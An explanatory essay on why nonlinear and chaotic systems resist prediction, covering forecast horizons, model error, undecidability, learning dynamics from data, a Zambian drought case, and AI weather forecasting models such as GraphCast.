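# The limits of prediction in nonlinear complex systems, and what they mean for designing AI that acts in them

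## What makes a system hard to predict

A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out their joint behaviour by studying each part alone. Examples include the weather, ecosystems, financial markets, power grids and societies. Forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well but do poorly with rain on a particular day next month, and the reasons for this difference apply to all these systems in varying combinations. Those reasons matter for artificial intelligence because AI programs have begun to act in such systems as well as describe them, and acting relies on some expectation of what the action will do.

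Complex systems have no standard definition. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places them between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact simply and predictably, and a roll of the dice. In motorway traffic, for example, a jam can form and dissolve without an accident or roadworks, purely because drivers brake in response to one another.

Most complex systems are nonlinear, meaning that doubling the input need not double the effect. In the standard textbook model of a queue, a supermarket cashier who is busy 45% of the time has on average 0.8 customers at the till, including the one being served. If arrivals double, the cashier is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 9.

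Feedback occurs when an effect influences its own cause. It can dampen a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warming room, or amplify it, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to a different state and does not readily return. For example, a canoe rights itself after leaning a little, but if it leans too far it capsizes and stays upside down.

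A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. As a baker stretches and folds dough, two poppy seeds that start side by side move apart in this way, because each stretch multiplies the distance between them. Chaos and complexity are separate properties, and even a system with a single variable can be chaotic.

### A drought in Zambia

In 2024 Zambia had its worst drought in over four decades. The country lost nearly half its maize, according to United Nations figures in *Drought’s inequalities* (2026), a briefing from the International Institute for Environment and Development. The drought also deprived rivers of water, and Zambia gets more than 80% of its electricity from hydropower, according to the UN Development Programme. In April 2024 the Zambezi ran at 20% of its long-term average. Kariba, the largest hydroelectric plant, fell to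 7% of its generating capacity and blackouts lasted up to 21 hours a day, according to *Global Drought Hotspots report catalogs severe suffering, economic damage* (2025), a release from the UN convention on desertification. (The International Water Management Institute's *Zambia’s thirst for solutions in the face of drought* gives the 7% as water left in the reservoir, so the figure is more reliable as a sign of severity than as a measure of output.) Without reliable power, farmers struggled to irrigate, so the blackouts added to the drought's effect on crops.

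In *Coping or collapsing*, Hadunka (2025) followed Zambian farming households from 2016 to 2019 and compared those that suffered rainfall shocks with those that didn't. Drought cut maize yields by roughly 32%, and the share of households making charcoal rose by 3 to 4 percentage points from a base of 20%. One year after a severe shock, households were still 7 percentage points more likely to make charcoal. Charcoal-making peaks in the months when farmers would otherwise prepare their fields, so Hadunka argues that one bad harvest helps cause the next, and that each cycle leaves fewer trees. Yields did stay low in the year after a shock, but households might have harvested less anyway if they were short of money for seed.

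Power cuts in cities may add to the same loop by raising demand for charcoal. A researcher at CIFOR, a forestry research centre, called them one of the primary drivers of that demand. Hadunka found that charcoal prices were stable across the survey years, which suggests that rural hardship rather than urban demand was the cause in that period, but the survey predates the 2024 blackouts.

The evidence on migration is thinner. UNDP describes "significant displacement" but gives no number. allAfrica's *Amid Worsening Droughts and Crop Failure, Zambians Call for Collective Climate Action* reports a survey in which 14% of Zambians said they had moved in response to changing weather. IIED and its partners surveyed 487 households in Mazyopa, an informal settlement in the capital, Lusaka. They found that 38% of respondents had arrived within the past five years, but did not attribute the moves to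 drought. They also found that 82% of respondents had gone through days without usable water. To forecast Mazyopa's growth, someone would need to know about rain over the Zambezi, water releases at Kariba and the charcoal trade, and could be wrong about each.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster did know every link. If the system is chaotic, there is still a limit, and it takes only a little algebra to find. Compare the true state of the system with the forecaster's estimate of it, which is off by a small initial error δ₀. Both follow the same rules from then on. In a chaotic system the gap between them grows, on average, as

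δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average exponential rate at which a small error grows. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the gap reaches the largest error its user can tolerate, Δ. Put Δ on the left, divide by δ₀ and take logarithms:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

This T is the forecast horizon, the lead time beyond which a forecast is no longer accurate enough for its purpose. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani give the same formula in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*. They conclude that the exponent largely determines the horizon, and that better measurement extends it only slowly because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error.

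The map x → 4x(1−x) makes this concrete. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply by four, and repeat with the result. Each step stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back, much as the baker does with the dough. The exponent is ln 2, or about 0.693, for almost every starting value, as *On a generalization of the logistic map* explains, so errors double at each step on average. With a tolerance of 0.1 the formula gives:

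| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| one thousandth | about 7 steps |
| one millionth | about 17 steps |
| one billionth | about 27 steps |
| one trillionth | about 37 steps |

Measuring a thousand times better adds about 10 steps, whether the forecaster starts from a crude instrument or a superb one.

These are averages, and a single step can multiply a small error by anything from almost nothing to four. *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* calculates this spread exactly. For example, if one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them first passes 0.1 at step 18, when the two values are 0.106 and 0.002. One step later, they are 0.379 and 0.008.

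The map is instructive because forecasts of it fail even though it has an exact solution. The value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿπθ₀), where θ₀ is computed from the starting value, so no simulation is needed. When θ₀ is written in binary, each doubling moves its digits one place to the left, and digits that pass the point no longer affect the answer. Step 50 therefore depends on digits from about the fiftieth onwards, which no instrument has measured and no faster computer or better program can supply. Cecconi and colleagues make the general point that tracking a chaotic system requires new information at a rate set by λ, which for this map is one binary digit per step.

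The formula assumes that the error stays small and grows at the rate λ throughout. But some systems with motion on many scales at once, such as turbulent fluids, may have a prediction horizon that stays finite however small the initial error becomes.

### Four sources of failure

A forecast can also go wrong through model error, the difference between the rules in the forecaster's model and those the system follows. Its effects can look the same as those of an error in the starting state. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting number in the map exactly but uses 3.999996 where the system has 4. The first step can then miss by up to one millionth, and the forecast horizon is again roughly 17 steps. Model errors for Zambia would be far cruder, such as leaving charcoal out of a model of the electricity supply. Still, better science and better AI can help most with model error, because a forecaster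 can discover and correct a wrong rule.

Chance events, such as a turbine breaking or a minister resigning, are harder to deal with. Whether an event counts as chance depends partly on what the forecaster can observe. An engineer who has seen a turbine's worn bearing will be less surprised when the turbine breaks. Cecconi and colleagues distinguish in principle between chaos and true randomness by how much new information appears as an observer looks at a system in finer detail. The rate of new information levels off in a chaotic system, but rises without bound in a truly random system with continuous states. With limited data, the two are hard to tell apart. In practice, forecasters can offer little more than probabilities for chance events.

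A system is also hard to predict when people in it respond to the forecast. If a government announces that maize will run short, traders may hoard and deepen the shortage, or import grain and prevent it. Researchers call this performative prediction. It does not arise in weather forecasting, because a forecast does not change the weather. The forecaster has to model how people will react to the announcement, and more data on last year's harvest cannot replace that. People may also react differently once they know that the forecast accounts for their reactions.

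### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

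In a town where it rains on 30 out of 100 days, one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. These forecasts have perfect calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but they don't help anyone choose a day to dry laundry outside. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days this forecaster says 15%, and it rains on 12. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.12. Skill is the accuracy a forecast adds over a simple reference such as the historical average. The second forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or about 43%, and the first forecaster's is zero.

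Researchers often score forecasts of quantities, such as tonnes of maize or a pupil's marks, with R², which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared errors to the squared errors from guessing the average every time. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, guessing the average gives 0, and a bad model can score below 0 on fresh data. Small values are easy to overrate. An R² of 0.2 means that squared errors are 20% smaller than those from guessing the average, but the typical error is only about 11% smaller.

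A forecast may score poorly because the forecaster is poor or because information is lacking. The irreducible error is the error that remains when a forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Xu and colleagues point out that estimating it is useful because, if the best existing method is already close to that limit, work on better algorithms is wasted. The irreducible error depends on what information is available, though, so new measurements may reduce it.

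### Detail and averages

Individual values of the map x → 4x(1−x) cannot be predicted past its horizon, but their long-run distribution is known exactly. According to *The Schröder functional equation and its relation to the invariant measures* (2009), the share of time the map spends below any value x is (2/π) arcsin √x, which is two thirds for x = 0.75. So a forecaster who has no idea what the value will be at step 1,000 can still say that it has a one-in-three chance of exceeding 0.75, and this forecast will be well calibrated over many runs.

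Weather and climate differ in the same way. Nobody can say in spring whether it will rain in Lusaka on a given December afternoon, but anyone can plan on a wet month because December falls in the rainy season. A climate forecast predicts such averages and how they shift when outside conditions change, for example when greenhouse gases trap more heat, so it does not need to get individual days right.

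Averages are dependable only while the rules that produce them stay the same. If the 4 in the logistic map is changed to 2, the values settle at 0.5 and the one-in-three forecast no longer holds. Model error and tipping points therefore threaten long-range forecasts more than chaos does. Zambia's planners long considered hydropower reliable, and a run of ordinary years would have given them no reason to doubt it.

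### Forecasting the effect of an action

The forecasts discussed so far are of what will happen, but someone who has to act often needs a causal forecast, a forecast of what would happen if they took a given action. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two people who care about rain. One must decide whether to carry an umbrella, the other whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the first person needs to know only the chance of rain. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dances cause rain, and a forecast of whether it will rain can't establish that, however accurate it is.

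They also write it as an equation. Let the payoff π depend on the action X₀ and the outcome Y. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of causes. This factor is zero for umbrellas, because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains. A rain dance has no direct value, so it is useful only if it causes rain.

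Many real decisions resemble the choice to carry an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain but doesn't affect the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues used insurance records to predict which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, too soon to gain much from the operation. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth that the model ranked most at risk. A doctor can use that ranking without knowing what kills the patients. But the researchers had to leave out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and the decision to operate would then have changed the outcome being predicted.

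An AI system that acts in a complex system is usually meant to change the outcome, and even a program that only predicts can end up changing it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a predictive model becomes an intervention once judges, doctors or caseworkers use it, because it changes how they decide. They argue that accuracy on past data therefore does not show that using the model makes anyone better off.

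Causal forecasts are also harder to check. Nobody can observe both what happened after an action and what would have happened without it, so the forecaster needs experiments or assumptions about how the system works. Past records alone can mislead. For example, a program might learn to predict the level of a reservoir like Kariba from decades of operating logs. In wet years the lake is full and operators release a lot of water, so the program links large releases with a high lake. It predicts well as long as the operators keep to their habits. But if it controlled the gates during a drought and was told to keep the lake high, it would open them and lower the lake further.

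## Mathematical limits on prediction

According to the formula for the forecast horizon, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they keep improving the initial measurement. In some systems, however, better measurements may not extend the forecast indefinitely. Mathematicians have also found deterministic systems whose long-run behaviour nobody can compute even from perfect data, and others whose long-run behaviour no program can be sure of learning. How much these results matter for a real system depends on their assumptions.

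### Lorenz's two results

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of a fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. Earlier equations described such a flow as a sum of many wave patterns, and Lorenz kept only three, as *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) recounts. That left three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

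dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the strength of the circulation, y and z describe how the temperature varies across and up the fluid, and the Greek letters are constants. With the constants Lorenz chose, the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 2.5 units of time. The gain is the same however precise the measurement already is.

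The phrase "butterfly effect" goes back to Lorenz's 1972 talk, "Predictability: Does the Flap of a Butterfly's Wings in Brazil Set Off a Tornado in Texas?" Philip Merilees, who convened the session, wrote the title while Lorenz was abroad. Lorenz had previously used a sea gull as his example.

By then Lorenz was more pessimistic about forecasting fluids that move on many scales at once, such as the atmosphere, where gusts a few metres across form within storms a thousand kilometres across. In a 1969 paper he proposed that the time before a forecast of such a fluid fails "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that this contradicts the horizon formula.

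The reasoning starts from the fact that small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 times the time. An error in eddies of one size takes roughly one turnover to spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, an error that starts in infinitely small ones ruins the whole forecast after

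T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

Suppose the largest eddies take a day to turn over. Measuring eddies down to an eighth of their size makes it possible to forecast the largest ones for about 2.3 days. Measuring down to a thousandth adds ten hours, down to a millionth adds another 24 minutes, and everything smaller adds 14 seconds. In the logistic map, by contrast, every thousandfold improvement in measurement extended the forecast by the same ten steps. The total of 2.7 turnover times is only a rough guide. If an error spreads to eddies four times as large in one turnover, the total is 1.7. Either way, the horizon is a small multiple of the turnover time, so forecasts of large, slow patterns last longer than forecasts of small ones.

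Simpler equations for the gap r between two forecasts show why the two results differ. If the gap grows at a rate equal to r, as in ordinary chaos, the time it takes to reach 1 from a starting gap r₀ is ln(1/r₀), which has no upper limit as r₀ shrinks. If it grows at the rate r^(1/3), as the distance between two balloons in turbulent air roughly does, the time is 1.5(1 − r₀^(2/3)), which never exceeds 1.5. The second equation also has more than one solution for balloons that start at the same point. They could stay together forever, with r = 0, or separate, with r = (2t/3)^(3/2). Valadão and colleagues connect the prediction horizon in turbulence to the same lack of a unique solution in the equations for a fluid without viscosity.

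Real fluids have viscosity, which smooths out the tiniest eddies. Below that scale errors grow exponentially and the horizon formula applies again, so in principle better measurement could extend the forecast without limit, but in practice it would add almost no time. In a wind of 10 metres per second, for example, eddies a kilometre across turn over in about 100 seconds. By Valadão and colleagues' formula, a forecaster who had already measured the tiniest eddies would have to shrink the remaining error by a factor of about 1 followed by 13,700 zeros to gain another 100 seconds.

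The random motion of molecules would interfere with prediction long before that. Valadão and colleagues tested its effect in a shell model, a simplified simulation that keeps one variable for each scale of motion and ignores position. They started two copies from the same state and gave them different molecular noise. Once the gap between the copies had outgrown the tiniest eddies, it grew just as it did in runs without noise. They also imitated the butterfly with a disturbance smaller than the tiniest eddies. Viscosity shrank the disturbance at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before it grew. In a real fluid, it might shrink until it was indistinguishable from molecular noise.

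These scaling arguments and simulations of simplified models do not prove that real fluids have a finite prediction horizon. In 2004, Tim Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* said it was still an open question whether the full fluid equations have one, and linked the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems.

### When the model is slightly wrong

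Forecasters deal with errors in the starting state by running the model many times from slightly different states and reporting the share of runs in which an event, such as rain, occurs. If the model follows the same rules as the system and the starting states reflect the real uncertainty, these probabilities are right, even in a chaotic system. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* that this method fails when a nonlinear model has even a slight error in its rules.

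In their example, a forecaster uses the map x → 4x(1−x), but the system follows a slightly different rule. With the values they chose, the true next value is y − 0.02y(1−y), where y = 4x(1−x). The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Yet if both start at 0.3, after ten steps the model gives 0.043 and the true value is 0.347. A forecaster who knew the starting value to within a billionth would find that all runs of the model agreed to within a millionth on a value near 0.043, and would therefore be extremely confident in a wrong forecast.

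Frigg and colleagues think the problem is general because many nonlinear systems lack structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its rules leaves the overall pattern of its motion intact, apart from some stretching. They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for quantitative prediction must first show that the model is safe to use this way.

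*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), the main reply, argues that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker condition than chaos. (The "hawkmoth effect" is the supposed counterpart of the butterfly effect.) In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows large, whereas a system lacks structural stability if even one rule close to its own produces a different pattern, however small the difference. Astronomers' models of the solar system also lack structural stability, yet they predict very well.

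In the family of maps x → rx(1−x), the map with r = 4 is chaotic, but there are values of r arbitrarily close to 4 for which the motion settles into a repeating cycle. Following work that Michael Jakobson published in 1981, mathematicians have proved that these values are rare near 4. Their share of an interval just below 4 approaches zero as the interval shrinks toward 4. A small random error in r will therefore almost certainly leave the map chaotic.

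Nabergall and colleagues also object to the claim that the two rules in the example are close. They prove that adding a small enough amount of any function to a rule keeps the largest one-step difference below 0.005. Rules that are "close" in this sense therefore include some with almost any long-run behaviour, and nothing suggests that climate scientists' mistakes resemble the one in the example. They also noticed that another paper by the same group printed the true rule with a small alteration and still gave the largest one-step difference as 0.005, although the alteration makes it 0.04.

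They accept that model error is the dominant source of error growth in weather forecasts, and they cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as an example. Seven to ten days ahead, the European ensemble predicted that the storm would come ashore at New York, while the American one predicted that it would head out to sea. They conclude that forecasters have to check each model against evidence, because no theorem shows that nonlinear models in general are either safe or unsafe.

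The reply is more convincing on the general claim. The example still shows that agreement among runs of one model cannot reveal whether the runs share an error. An AI system that estimates its uncertainty by running a single learned model from many starting points can therefore be confidently wrong. Comparing separately built models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Questions that no computation can settle

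In the chaotic examples so far, the forecaster's data or rules were slightly off. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described simple deterministic systems that a forecaster cannot always predict, even with exactly the right data and rules. Moore's paper, *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, builds on a result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which in every case. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then runs for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

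A computation can also be described as the motion of a point. A computer can be modeled as a device that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. If the symbols to its right are the decimal digits of one number and the symbols to its left are the digits of another, the two numbers give the coordinates of a point in a square. When the device moves one place along the tape, a digit passes from one number to the other. This stretches the square tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other, much as the baker does to the dough. Moore showed that rules of this kind can imitate any computer, and that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can too. If the program finishes when the point enters a certain region, no general procedure can tell, for every starting point, whether the point will ever get there.

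The result applies only to questions about whether something will ever happen. Anyone can find out where the point will be after a thousand steps by applying the rule a thousand times. The result also rules out only a procedure that works for all starting points, and the question is easy to answer for many individual ones. The imitation computer stores its data in digits far beyond the decimal point, and in a physical version, a disturbance of one part in a trillion would corrupt everything from about the twelfth digit onwards. For something as noisy as the weather or an economy, chaos and chance would therefore make forecasts fail long before undecidability mattered.

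Since the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram has made a looser and more sweeping claim, called computational irreducibility. He argues that many systems allow no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that some of these automata can imitate any computer, which gives the claim a firm basis for questions about their indefinite future. The claim remains a conjecture for economies or societies.

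Irreducibility is also different from chaos. The logistic map is chaotic, yet a formula gives its value at any step without computing the earlier ones. A system may also have no shortcut for predicting its full detail but still be predictable in outline. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some automata Wolfram would call irreducible follow simpler, predictable rules when neighbouring cells are grouped together. Even where no shortcut exists, a forecaster with a good model can simulate every step, which takes more computation but still produces a forecast in time if the computer runs faster than the system.

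### Learning the rules from data

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows the system's rules, or something close to them. Machine-learning systems often have only records of past behaviour. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) examines what a program can learn from any number of such records, at any precision.

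One goal in studying a nonlinear system is to find the spectrum of its Koopman operator. This operator takes any measurement of the system, such as its temperature, and gives the same measurement one step later. The operator is linear even when the system is not, so researchers can break the system's behaviour down into simple patterns that repeat, grow or fade. The spectrum lists the rates and rhythms of those patterns. For example, if a disc makes half a turn at every step, each point returns to its place after two steps. Every measurement is the sum of a part that stays constant and a part that changes sign at each step, so the spectrum consists of +1 and −1.

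Their main construction sets this half-turn against a second motion of the disc, in which the angle of turn varies with the distance from the centre. The second motion contains every rhythm, and its spectrum is a whole circle. For any proposed learning program, the construction then goes as follows:

1. Give the program data from the second motion. If the program works, at some stage it must report something close to the whole circle. By then it has used only finitely many data points.
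2. Go back to the half-turn and distort the disc like a rubber sheet, keeping areas the same, until the half-turn matches the data used so far. The result is a half-turn in disguise, so the right answer is +1 and −1. But the program has received the same data as before and reports the circle.
3. Leave everything outside a small central disc as it is and put a copy of the second motion inside. Wait until the program again reports something close to the circle, then replace the copy with another disguised half-turn that matches the new data.
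4. Repeat this in smaller and smaller discs that shrink towards the centre. In the limit they form a single continuous motion, which is a disguised half-turn throughout.

On this final system the program keeps returning to the wrong answer however much data it collects. Colbrook and colleagues prove that for any randomised program, the class contains a system on which its chance of converging to the right answer is at most 50%. They prove the same for certain smooth motions along a line, in which points move gradually towards one end. The spectrum of these systems depends on how quickly the steps shrink near that end, and the pattern can always change again closer to the end than the data have reached.

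Their positive results show what information the program lacked. Suppose the forecaster knows that the system preserves volume, as this one does, and also knows a bound on how sharply the rule can vary from one point to the next. A single algorithm then converges to the right spectrum for every such system. At each stage it can also certify that the patterns it has found are close to real ones, but not, in general, that it has found them all. Methods that work without this knowledge need up to three successive limits. For example, the amount of data may have to grow without bound for a fixed set of measurements before the set is enlarged. No single schedule for increasing these quantities together works for every system.

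Colbrook and colleagues applied their methods to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice to forecast, one to six months ahead, whether ice would cover at least 15% of each grid cell. For 2012 to 2020, their model was more accurate at lead times beyond one month than both IceNet, a deep-learning system, and SEAS5, a physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet took more than a day on a graphics processor. Colbrook and colleagues add that chaos in the atmosphere and noise in the observations would limit such forecasts even with unlimited data.

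The impossibility theorems construct, for any given program, a system on which it fails, so they do not show that any particular system, such as sea ice, is unlearnable. For any fixed system, some program gives the right answer, if only by always giving that answer, but nobody knows in advance which program to trust. The 50% figure is a worst case over a whole class and does not measure how often programs fail on the systems people meet in practice. Scientists also usually know something about a system beforehand, such as a conservation law or a limit on how abruptly conditions can change, and the positive results show how much that can help.

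A program that cannot learn the spectrum may still be able to forecast. On the disc, nearby points move to nearby places, so a program with dense enough data can predict the next step to any desired accuracy, but it cannot reliably learn the long-run pattern. Real problems are harder in one respect, because most real data sets record only part of the system's state, whereas the program in the theorems can observe all of it.

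### Estimating a ceiling from past records

A forecaster who has a long record of a system but no model of it can still estimate how predictable the record is. The usual method is to treat the record as a string of symbols, such as the phone mast nearest to a person each hour, and estimate its entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits of new information in each symbol, given all the earlier ones. It is zero for a string that repeats the same cycle and one bit per toss for a string of fair coin tosses.

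A common way to estimate entropy is to go to each position in the record and find the shortest sequence starting there that has not occurred before. In a repetitive record these sequences are long. The entropy S is roughly log₂ n divided by their average length, where n is the length of the record. An inequality from information theory then turns S into a ceiling Π on the share of symbols that any method could guess correctly:

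S = −Π log₂ Π − (1−Π) log₂(1−Π) + (1−Π) log₂(N−1)

Here N is the number of possible symbols. For a person who moves among ten places with an entropy of 0.79 bits per hour, the equation gives an accuracy ceiling of 90%. Even the best possible method may do worse, because the calculation assumes that when the most likely place is wrong, the other nine are equally likely. In the best-known application, published in 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues used three months of phone records from about 50,000 people and estimated an average ceiling of 93% for guessing a person's location in the next hour.

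Such a figure depends heavily on what the record contains. People spend most hours in the same place as the hour before. If someone moves once every ten hours on average, a method that always guesses "no change" is right 90% of the time but predicts none of the moves. If the record listed only the moves, the ceiling could be far lower for the same person over the same months.

Adding a variable can raise the limit on accuracy just as sharply. Suppose an employer tosses a coin each evening to decide whether a worker comes in the next day, then messages the worker the decision. The worker's attendance record has an entropy of one bit per day, so a forecaster who has only that record can't be right more than half the time in the long run. A forecaster who also sees the messages can be right 100% of the time.

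The same is true of the logistic map. If an observer records only whether each value is above or below 0.5, the record is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses, and the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 50%. But someone who measured the starting value to within a trillionth could predict most of roughly the next 37 entries. The entropy method would not reveal this, because the record leaves out the digits needed for those predictions.

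A short record may miss patterns that take years to repeat. The estimate also assumes that the habits or rules behind the record stay the same, so a change in the ceiling can be a sign that they have changed. Xu and colleagues note that large changes in predictability often accompany changes in a system or its surroundings, and give the example of natural disasters, which alter how predictably people move.

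## Weather forecasting: the best-measured case

Weather is the best practical test of these limits. For decades, forecasting centres have predicted global weather every day and scored each forecast within a couple of weeks. For large-scale weather, they usually score the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, because the flow there steers weather systems near the ground. The anomaly correlation measures how closely the predicted map of departures from the seasonal average matches the real one. A perfect match scores 1, and a map with no information scores about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful while it scores at least 0.6.

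In a 2015 review, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. By 2019, daily forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable to nine or ten days, according to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*.

### Where the two weeks came from

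The two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. People often credit it to Lorenz, but his 1963 model set no precise limit, as *Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* points out. Charney's group used early computer models of the global atmosphere to see how fast small errors grew. In one model, by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, errors doubled in about five days, and from this the group extrapolated a limit of about two weeks. At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate in effect assumes that forecasts start with about a seventh of the error that makes them useless.

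The evidence for exactly two weeks was thin. Other models of the time gave different doubling times, as Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) note. In one of the 1966 experiments, the Northern Hemisphere did not lose all predictability until day 26, according to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. The doubling time also depends on the size of the weather system. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) notes that a doubling time of five days applies only to the largest patterns, and that Lorenz put it at a few minutes for structures such as thunderstorms.

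Later estimates are consistent with small errors growing fast. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang's team at Penn State found that cutting the starting error tenfold would extend mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days, a gain of roughly five days. If errors always took five days to double, the gain would instead be about 17 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) cites simulations in which two nearly identical runs of a detailed model stop diverging after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. It also cites an estimate of about 23 days for forecasts that average many runs. These studies define the limit differently and all depend on models, so they support only an approximate limit of two to three weeks for large-scale weather.

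### How ensembles work

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates, in small time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, is represented only by approximate formulas. An ensemble is a set of runs from slightly different starting states, and each run is called a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses 50 members. Centres also slightly vary the formulas for small-scale processes between members (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*).

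An ensemble can show that several distinct outcomes are possible. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the ECMWF ensemble members split into several clusters of possible storm positions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate the weakness of averages. The average of such clusters can be a place where hardly any member puts the storm.

But ensembles are often too narrow. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined ECMWF's 2022 forecasts of temperature near the ground. The ensemble's spread was only 65–70% of what the forecast errors warranted at short lead times, and about 88% at five days. Weather services therefore adjust new forecasts statistically, based on how past forecasts compared with what happened.

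### How an AI weather model learns and runs

Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics model. During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state usually 6 to 24 hours later. A training program compares the prediction with ERA5, adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

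To forecast further ahead, an AI weather model takes its own output as the next input. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two states six hours apart and produces the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics models, and they beat the best physics models on many standard scores up to ten days ahead. They still rely on physics models, which are used to produce ERA5 and the starting states of most AI forecasts.

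One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that a program would find a past day almost identical to today and copy what followed, and such close matches almost never occur in the global atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why neural networks need far less data. A network learns a smooth rule for how the atmosphere changes over one short time step, and it can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another.

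The first AI weather models gave a single forecast. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible futures, which smooths out peaks. Newer models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, produce ensembles of forecasts by feeding random numbers into the network. Each draw gives a different plausible future.

### Skilful for 33 days, in hindsight

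Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to ask how long a forecast could last if it began from the best possible starting state. They took 732 start times in 2020 and did the following for each:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state and compare the result with the weather that followed.
2. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, make them, and repeat up to 100 times.
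3. Lengthen the run by three days and adjust the starting state again, until the run covers two weeks.

The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for every start time. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the runs to 32 days. The anomaly correlation of these hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and their skill was statistically significant to day 33.

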